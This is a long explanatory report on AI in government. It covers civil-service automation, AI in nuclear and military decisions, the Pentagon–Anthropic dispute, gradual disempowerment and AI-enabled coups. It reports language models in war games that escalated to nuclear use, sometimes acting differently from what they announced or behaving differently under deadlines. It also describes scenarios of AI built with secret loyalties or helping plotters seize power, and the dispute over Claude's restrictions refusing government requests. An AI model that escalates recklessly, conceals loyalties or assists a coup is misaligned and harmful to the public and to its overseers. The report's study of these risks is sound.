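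In a ten-month French trial on real work, an AI assistant cut the time officials spent on writing by about 12 per cent and on summarising documents by about 16 per cent. An official who works 40 hours a week, including 15 hours of writing and five of summarising, would save 1.8 hours on writing and 0.8 on summarising, or 6.5 per cent of her week. That is less than half of what the Dutch plan needs, even if managers could turn every saved hour into a job cut. They often cannot, because the savings are spread across many people. If 15 officials each save two and a half hours a week, the total is about one full-time job, but managers cannot cut a job unless somebody reorganises the work. The French government is giving the assistant to all public employees but says it will not accept AI that replaces them.

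The trial may underestimate what AI could do by 2035. An official has to ask a conversational assistant for help with each step, whereas an AI agent with access to the records could collect them, check them against the rules and prepare the whole decision. In September 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that governments' use of AI trailed the private sector and that projects often remained at the pilot stage. It reviewed 200 uses of AI and identified a shortage of skills, poor access to data, costs and old IT systems as the main barriers. A better model would not remove these barriers by itself, so the Dutch plan to standardise IT systems may matter more than the choice of AI.

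People outside government also use AI, which can create work for officials. In August 2026 Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and his co-authors published a study of "agentic flooding", their term for a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests that AI makes easy to produce. They documented 84 cases in 11 countries. Most involved chatbots drafting polished, legal-sounding text rather than agents acting on their own.

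A collection of cases can show that the problem exists in many places, but not how much extra work it causes overall or how many of the claims are unjustified. Some people are probably using AI to claim what the state already owed them. A chatbot that wrote appeals would have helped Robodebt's victims. Schmitz and his colleagues warn that quick remedies such as fees could shut out people with genuine claims.

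Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, cites these complaints as one reason to doubt that the government will meet its target. She also notes that past civil service cuts led to more hiring later. A government that cannot hire will be tempted to use AI to answer the complaints that AI wrote, and AI might then handle both sides of a dispute until it reached a judge.

### Tasks, jobs and authority

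Starmer was talking about tasks and Kyle about jobs, and Monge argues that treating these as the same is a mistake. He draws on *Messy Jobs*, a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, which describes a job as a bundle of tasks. An employer can separate the tasks in a weak bundle and give some to AI without losing much, but separating those in a strong bundle destroys value because they depend on each other.

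Monge gives an example of AI automating most of the writing in a job without automating the job itself. An adviser uses AI to prepare a briefing for a minister, and it may write 80 per cent of the words. The adviser then cuts one paragraph and adds a sentence, because she knows what the minister has already heard and which department will object. Most of the value comes from those two changes, which she can make only because she has spent years dealing with these people.

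Authority is the recognised power to make decisions that bind other people, together with the duty to answer for them. Monge argues that government consists partly of settling conflicts between interests, choosing between values and answering for the result. Suppose a town has money to repair either a school or a bridge. An AI system might predict the costs and benefits of both more accurately than any official. Better predictions would narrow many political disagreements, but parents and commuters would still disagree about which repair matters more. The losing side has more reason to accept the decision from a council it can vote out than from an AI system that weighed the benefits differently.

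On this view, AI can do a great deal of government work without controlling the government. Monge writes that AI may soon be technically able to process benefit claims, but that the law still requires an official to answer for each decision. He expects most public jobs to change, but fewer to disappear than the headlines suggest.

The obvious reply is that an official can still sign decisions after losing real control over them. Suppose the caseworker for Anna, the warehouse worker with the back injury, used to spend 30 minutes on each file, 10 reading it and 20 writing the decision. The agency then loses 45 per cent of its staff, while appeals written with chatbots increase its workload by 20 per cent. The remaining caseworkers have just under 14 minutes per file. If AI writes the drafts, this is enough time to read the file properly and change the decision if necessary. If the agency loses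 60 per cent of its staff instead, they have 10 minutes. A caseworker can still read the file, but she has no time to telephone Anna or write a different decision, and a manager who wants further savings will try to cut the reading time next.

Both offices are officially at level 2, but the second is moving toward level 3. Ministers and parliament set a budget that left each official with more files to sign, but they never chose to move the office to level 3.

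Monge's own argument also partly supports this reply. He points out that officials who understand a case well can explain the decision better, and that having to justify it improves their understanding. If AI writes the reasons, the official who signs them may understand the case less well than the one who used to write them. Splitting up a strong bundle worsens judgement, but a government may do it anyway because its accounts show the savings and usually not the harm.

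An official's signature still has some value, because she can refuse to sign, and a court can ask her why she didn't refuse. That power to refuse is also one of the ways a state depends on its citizens. But it protects Anna only if the official has enough time and knowledge to notice when something is wrong, and enough job security to say so. The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act do not set a maximum number of files per person.

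The Dutch plan cannot be placed on the scale yet because the government has not said what AI will do. If AI only summarises records and drafts letters, most of the work would stay at levels 1 and 2, and the savings would probably have to come from agencies doing less. To replace large numbers of caseworkers, agencies would need to let some decisions take effect without a person reading them, which is level 3. The plan does not move towards level 5, because ministers and parliament would still set the aims.

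The Dutch cuts would also be harder to reverse than the Albanian appointment. Rama could switch Diella off at any time, and ministries would go on awarding contracts as they do now. A Dutch agency that had cut 60 per cent of its staff would first have to recruit and train replacements, probably while complaints kept arriving.

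## AI in decisions about war and nuclear weapons

Of all the government decisions that AI might take over, launching nuclear weapons could lead to mass death most directly. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people within an hour, and no court could undo it the way it can order a government to repay benefits it wrongly stopped. A false warning and a quick response would be enough to cause such a launch, even without superintelligence or a machine with hostile aims.

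A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take half that. After officers detect a launch, assess it and reach the president, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. No country has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers can test warning systems only on simulations and other kinds of launch.

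A government that expects its opponent to decide faster also has a reason to speed up. In a 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". He told his department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". He was writing about military AI in general, but the pressure he described also applies to nuclear weapons.

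### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations with Washington were very poor, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

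The computer rated its warning as highly reliable. Petrov doubted it because of what he knew beyond the satellite data: a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance of a real attack on any night is one in a million, and that a warning system gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. Over a million nights, it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, even though the system is right on 99.99 per cent of nights.

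Petrov's case shows that a person can stop a machine's error, but not how often people do. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. He believed another officer on the same shift might have reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty. A programmer could also have turned his best argument into a rule, such as distrusting any warning of only a few missiles, but only if someone had thought of that rule beforehand.

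### War games between language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models that are long obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight countries for 14 turns, starting from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each combination of model and starting situation ten times. All five models escalated to some degree, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and its stated reason for one nuclear strike was little more than that it had the weapons.

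*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated this design with two simple, non-technical changes to how people used the models, and escalation fell substantially. That is encouraging, but it also means a careless or aggressive user could increase escalation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, King's College London, 2026) used newer models, though stronger ones have since replaced them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three of the higher levels of escalation.

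| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are based on only 14 sides per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so Gemini's 7 per cent is a single game. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation escalated its already extreme choices. The first column counts any action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, so it may include games in which a model only threatened a larger strike.

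In 95 per cent of games, both sides at least made nuclear threats or put forces on alert. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only 17 per cent of games without a deadline but in every game with one, so it could have seemed cautious in a safety test that set no deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot completely separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios. Still, this may be his most useful finding, because real nuclear decisions have deadlines.

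The games do not show how likely a real command system is to start a war. Payne gave the models fictional leaders to play, one of them described as unpredictable, and every game ended with a winner, which rewards aggression. No one knows whether a model that launches missiles in a story would recommend doing so to a real president. The study also had no human players. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. The games give good reason not to assume that AI will be restrained by default, but they are weak evidence for more specific conclusions.

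### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time China had joined the United States in saying so. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

The Lima statement is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide for inspections. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice a leader would rely on to make it. Governments are modernising the systems that provide both. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how officers process, verify and present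 the information.

Progress since Lima has been poor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that countries are already integrating AI without the necessary safeguards and calls for every nuclear state to review its systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments still have to turn a broad political principle into working safeguards.

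There are even fewer limits on conventional autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Countries have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

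The most public argument about autonomous weapons began over a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

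In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he wrote that today's best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work on improving the systems' reliability. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

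The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", Newsday reported. He said no company should "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Taken at their word, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide than about what AI should do now, but they were further apart on what it should do in the future. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomy, The Republic reported. The military wants to give drone swarms more autonomy to compete with China.

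According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official also described a meeting in which Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a hypothetical nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei's answer was, in effect, to call Anthropic. We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a 'God Complex'* reported that Anthropic denied this account. The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since nobody should need a supplier's permission with minutes left to stop a missile. But the district court found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

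On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In August a district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the defence secretary. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still waiting for an answer in late November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed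 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

A company's contract is a weak limit on autonomous weapons because the customer can find another supplier. The argument that elected governments should set the rules is strong, but it is less reassuring because legislatures have not set any.

### Should AI make these decisions?

Speed is the best argument for delegating missile defence to machines. Ships and air-defence batteries have long had automatic modes because a crew may not react in time. A mistake usually just wastes an interceptor, but in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. Speed is a much weaker argument for delegating nuclear retaliation. The main nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines that a first strike would probably miss, so they can wait until they know whether an attack is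 real.

In Payne's games, AI's lack of fear did not reliably produce restraint. A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour at least as much as fear might change a person's. This weakens the case for preferring AI on the grounds that people panic, get tired and misread screens.

One argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that it deters an enemy who hopes to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to launch the missiles. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In earlier survey experiments in Britain, including one with members of parliament, they found that automated threats could be more credible because they reduce human control.

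But this loss of control also means that nobody can stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. If automation cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, it would make nuclear war less likely only if the system's chance of launching by mistake were below one in 2,000 a year. Nobody could establish that from experience without running the system for thousands of years.

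Replacing people with AI also removes chances to catch errors. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that because today's officers and soldiers can exercise some independent judgement, one hack, mistake or illegal order is unlikely to misdirect the whole force, but that it might if AI replaced them. He suggests borrowing safeguards from nuclear command: authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one part of the system can reach, and requiring more than one party to approve major attacks. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two but often resist the third because it constrains them.

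There is a good case for letting AI intercept missiles but a poor one for letting it launch nuclear weapons, which few governments openly propose. It is more likely that a leader will formally make the final decision but have almost no real choice by then.

Suppose a president has eight minutes to respond to a possible nuclear attack. AI combines the satellite and radar data, rates an attack as 97 per cent certain and recommends one of three responses. His officers spend five minutes checking that the system is working and getting him on the line. In the remaining three minutes he can reject the recommendation, but he cannot examine the raw data or find out what the software discarded, and all his advisers are looking at the same summary. Automation bias makes him even more likely to agree. On the five-level scale this is level 2, because nothing happens until he gives the order. In practice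 it may be closer to level 4, since nobody can appeal against a launch.

Petrov had worse technology but was in a better position because he knew the system's weaknesses, could check its warning against separate radar evidence, and did not have to assume an attack by default. To give a president the same advantages, a government would need independent sensors, officers who know how the AI fails, and forces that can survive long enough for the president to wait. The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima requires none of these.

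## The argument that states will stop needing their citizens

In the cases so far, a government gave software one particular job or considered doing so. The gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens when governments, companies and everyone else give software nearly every job. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the argument at length in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. That year's conference version was titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument is much less famous than the one about hostile superintelligence, and most of the audience for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from October 2026, probably hadn't heard of it before.

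### How the argument works

States and markets mostly serve people, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence them deliberately, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because states and markets need them. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to fight. It also needs most people to consent to its rule, because no police force can coerce a whole population at once. This influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has needed its people.

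Governments have often granted rights when they needed people. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men and to many women in 1918, during the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. The need for people seems to have helped bring about both changes, though campaigners had also demanded them for years.

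AI could remove each of these needs. Companies run largely by AI could pay the taxes, AI agents could process the files, and autonomous weapons could do the fighting. Cheap surveillance and persuasion might make consent matter less. AI could do all this without outthinking everyone, as long as it did most of the work well enough and cost less than people.

Competition then pushes everyone to replace people with AI. If one insurer replaces its claims staff and cuts its prices by a tenth, its competitor has to do the same or lose customers. Governments face similar pressure from their budgets, as in the Dutch plan to cut 25,000 officials, and from rival armies. An organisation that keeps its staff bears all the disadvantages of that choice, but if it replaces them, it bears only a tiny part of the resulting loss of human influence.

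Losses in one area also make the others worse. As AI earns more of a country's income, its owners have more money to lobby against laws that require human staff, and repealing those laws would move still more work to AI. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and provides more of their company. People who get their news and friendship from AI may find it harder to organise against it, or may not want to. A government that depends less on its voters has less reason to do anything about this.

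In the end, people cannot control resources or influence what happens to them. In the worst case, they cannot feed themselves because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe.

Any of this could happen without a hostile AI. The insurer's AI does what its managers ask, the tax office's AI does what the minister asks, and a news site's AI gives readers what they click on. Each system can be perfectly aligned with its operator, but nobody is in charge of the whole. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, discussed this on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced the claim that humanity could lose control over its future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions, and called it slightly counterintuitive.

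### What a strike costs the government

Citizens have leverage over a state that needs their work. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a month, 60 of them from taxes on work, and all its workers strike for better pensions that would cost the government 120 units in total. The state loses 60 units in taxes each month, so after two months refusing has cost as much as giving in. The full loss is larger, because companies with no workers also stop paying taxes on sales and profits.

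Now suppose AI does most of the work. The state still collects 100 units a month, but only 10 come from taxing work. The same strike would have to last a year before it cost the government 120 units, and few households can go a year without wages. AI would keep the trains running during the strike. It would also keep the companies running, so the other 90 units would still come in.

However, the government now relies on the companies that pay the missing 50 units, and they can threaten to leave. This is a serious worry because the industry is so concentrated that the government may have to bargain with three companies instead of its workers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

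Raising taxes on the remaining workers would not restore the old position. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the maximum tax revenue is about 46 per cent of GDP. If workers receive 10 per cent, it is below 10 per cent, however high the tax rate.

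### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from something like oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Irwin and colleagues argue that such governments have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that governments that relied on tax revenue from AI would be in the same position.

The Gulf monarchies only partly fit this argument. Their citizens have little say over who rules them, but many receive free health care, subsidies and secure government jobs. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, so the state hardly needs its own citizens as workers, yet it keeps them comfortable. Their situation is closer to disempowerment without poverty than to the worst outcome the argument predicts. The monarchies are also only a partial test, because their rulers still rely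 on some citizens as officials and soldiers.

Norway, the best-known exception, has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found large oil fields there in 1969. It taxes the oil industry heavily, saves the money in a public fund and normally spends only the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year. Irwin and colleagues call Norway a rentier state too, but this stretches the term, because most Norwegians work and their taxes are still very important to the budget. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a windfall if they come first, but not what happens when a state can do without its workers.

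Botswana is a useful second case because it was very poor when it became independent in 1966, shortly before geologists found diamonds. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a country's institutions before the money arrives may matter more than the money. That would be encouraging for today's democracies, but governments funded by oil still need people to run ministries and protect rulers, and AI could do that work as well.

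### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit that was supposed to storm the Russian parliament building did not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this kind of check. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to co-operate, and those people can refuse, stall or warn others, which AI replacements might not do. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers. A head of state could openly staff the government and army with AI loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would spread as the government adopted copies of it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design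 weapons.

Unlike these scenarios, gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seize power. But it could make a later coup easier, because a government that replaces its officials with AI to save money also removes people who might have refused to help.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) uses a standard definition of a coup and notes that AI can contribute to a coup, but that an event does not become one merely because AI coordinates it. It also draws on Naunihal Singh's research on how soldiers' expectations affect the outcome of coups. Military units are more likely to comply with plotters who appear to be in control and to have support. A plotter whose forces obey regardless would not need to persuade anyone that he was winning.

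The same work describes a less dramatic possibility, in which officials keep the power to approve policies but machine-run infrastructure determines which ones are feasible. For example, a finance minister might be free to approve any budget, but the payment system could carry out only three.

Human soldiers are a very imperfect check, since they carry out most coups and have often fired on crowds when ordered to. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be safer. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI that follows the law and will not assist a coup, with audits for hidden loyalties. But governments may not want to buy such a system, because they may see the ability to refuse, though valuable in a coup, as a defect in everyday use. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the appeals court majority held Claude's built-in restrictions against the company.

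### Can voters act in time?

Voters would keep their formal powers throughout most of this process, and they have been warned in detail before it is far advanced. While they still have leverage, they could tax AI, require a human official for certain decisions or ban autonomous police.

Welfare states also give some reason to doubt that governments care only about people they need. Rich countries spend large sums on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in large numbers, and that today's workers support pensions because they expect to need them. That is a good reply, but it means accepting that votes can protect people who have no economic leverage of their own.

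It is less clear what protects the votes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how control runs in both directions in a democracy. Voters limit a government's options by threatening to remove it, but people in power can also limit voters, for instance by restricting free speech. When a ruler loses an election and refuses to leave, it may take strikes and disobedient soldiers to force him out. Respect for the law might be enough without them, but a country that passed its safeguards early would not have to test whether it is.

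### Would aligned AI protect people?

If AI systems do what their users want, they could help people defend their interests. Anna, the warehouse worker with the back injury, could have an assistant that reads every bill before parliament, warns her if one would cut her benefit and drafts a letter to her representative. Millions of such assistants could make governments much easier to supervise.

But a warning gives Anna no leverage. She may understand exactly what is happening and still have nothing the government needs. The insurer's managers could be just as well informed, but their own assistants would correctly tell them that keeping human staff while competitors automate would ruin the company. AI could help all the insurers negotiate an agreement, which would be a real improvement, but someone would still have to enforce it.

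People may also become worse at judging what they want. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let language models form their opinions may become less able to reason independently. It cites research by Bai and colleagues in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences on contested issues. It proposes that AI give people several options instead of a single recommendation, and that people check what AI produces in their name. Assistants designed this way would be slower and less convenient, so competition may not favour them. Letting aligned AI govern outright would go further and hand government decisions over to it.

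### Could people live on capital instead of wages?

If AI earns most of the income, people could own the AI. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put the proceeds of a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the plan included dividend payments and money for housing and other public needs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed a fund to share the gains from owning AI.

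Such a fund could prevent a lot of poverty. If its shares came with votes, it could also give the public some control over the companies, which a monthly payment would not. But the government could still take the fund away. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half because the state was short of money. Alaskans could at least vote against him. A government that stops paying a dividend saves money and loses only goodwill because, unlike an employer paying wages, it gets no work in return.

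Duvenaud worried on the podcast that this goodwill might run out. The resources that support one person on a basic income could perhaps run millions of virtual beings, which might seem more sympathetic and even morally superior. People could come to think it irresponsible to spend so much on a "legacy human". This scenario is very speculative, but people who depend on goodwill would be vulnerable even without virtual beings, since anybody with a better use for the money could make a similar argument.

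### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the feedback in their scenarios only makes the danger worse, whereas people in real societies also notice what is happening, interpret it and fight back.

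Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots against threshing machines two decades later. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike, partly over AI. He notes that many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. He doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

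Jedlička's main new idea is the "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms everything. This upheaval could redirect or stop AI development before that point is reached. Widespread belief in a prediction of disempowerment might therefore keep it from coming true.

Jedlička's critique leaves open the possibility that gradual scenarios could end in an irreversible loss. He discusses lock-in, in which early choices become very hard to reverse. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that people could lose control for good even if they coexisted peacefully with AI. He rejects the idea that the path would be smooth and uniform. His paper makes such a path look less likely, but some of the alternatives he describes are violent, and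 he does not specify when resistance would succeed.

History only partly supports the hope that popular resistance would work. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Irwin and colleagues describe the period from about 1790 to 1830, when wages stagnated although output per worker grew quickly. British workers later won higher pay, legal unions and the vote, but by then factories could not run without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence on workers.

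They consider revolt only briefly, and assume that security forces with advanced AI would contain it. Jedlička is right to object, because a government would have to build those forces while it still depended on its citizens, and many people would see what it was doing. So the disagreement is largely about whether people become angry enough to act before they lose the means to do so. The September 2026 warnings suggest that at least some of the alarm will come early.

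### Token taxes and other remedies

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies usually charge businesses by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on each sale of tokens. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sells.

The tax would go to the country where the customer is, which matters because most countries have no large AI company whose profits or shares they could tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) modelled a country that gets its AI from a foreign multinational, which charges a licence fee and books the profit abroad. In the long run, corporate tax collected almost nothing from that profit, while a digital levy raised substantial revenue.

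A token tax would be hard to enforce, because companies would have a reason to report too few tokens. The same sentence can be split into different numbers of tokens, and some models produce hidden reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing providers to check the counts in three stages:

1. The provider tries to verify the number of tokens from outside, without access to the model's internal workings.
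2. If that fails, the company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. The idea comes from "norm taxes" in resource-rich countries such as Norway.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect how the model generated the text.

Nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would depend on the inspections that companies are least likely to accept. A company that runs an open model on its own computers could avoid the cloud providers.

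One alternative is to tax the computing operations themselves. That would be easier to audit, but if engineers made a model twice as efficient, the tax on the same output would halve even though the model replaced just as much human work. Another problem is that the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together. To avoid discouraging innovation, they would exempt small companies and delay the tax until AI profits are very large.

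They would tax only final consumption, so the insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no tax on that AI. This protects investment but does little to make companies keep human workers.

A more basic problem is that a token tax restores the government's lost revenue but not its need for people. In the strike example, the tax could supply the missing 50 units, but the strike would still cost only 10 a month. A state that relied on token taxes would look a lot like an oil state. Irwin and colleagues recognise the incentive problem, which is why they want the law in place before governments lose their reason to pass it. How the government spends the money may matter more than how it collects it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports on an American bill that would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder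 care. People in those jobs would do work that others depend on, which would give them a little more leverage than a cheque would.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the token tax alongside taxes on data centres, chips, data and automation. Some American progressives promoted such plans before the midterm elections, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Virginia has approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first of its kind in the United States (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They note that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other AI laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. They also warn that taxation may be a poor remedy for violations of rights, such as discrimination. Losing one's political influence seems to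 be such a violation, so taxes would need to accompany laws that keep people in positions where they can refuse.

### What would show that it is happening

Job losses alone would not confirm the argument. Irwin and colleagues cite early evidence that AI has hurt young workers in exposed occupations while experienced workers have held steady, but ordinary technological change can have the same effect. If the argument is right, governments will also become less responsive to people as they need them less.

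One sign would be a long fall in the share of revenue from taxing work while total revenue holds up. If the argument is right, governments in that position should start conceding less to strikes and protests, and their laws should follow majority opinion less closely. Another sign would be a government trying to take decisions back from AI, as Australia and the Netherlands did from simpler systems, and finding that it no longer has anyone who can make them. If governments that rely heavily on AI keep reversing unpopular uses of it, that would count against the argument.

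Most of these signs could have other causes. Unions have been losing members in many rich countries since the 1980s, for example, which weakened strikes long before language models existed. Comparing countries would help, because if the argument is right, those that automate fastest should show the largest changes. A researcher would also have to check whether automation came first, since a government that already ignores its citizens may be quicker to replace them.

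## The argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone

The better-known argument for existential risk is about a superintelligence that does something other than what its operator asked, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did as asked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the bluntest version of this argument in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes much the same case.

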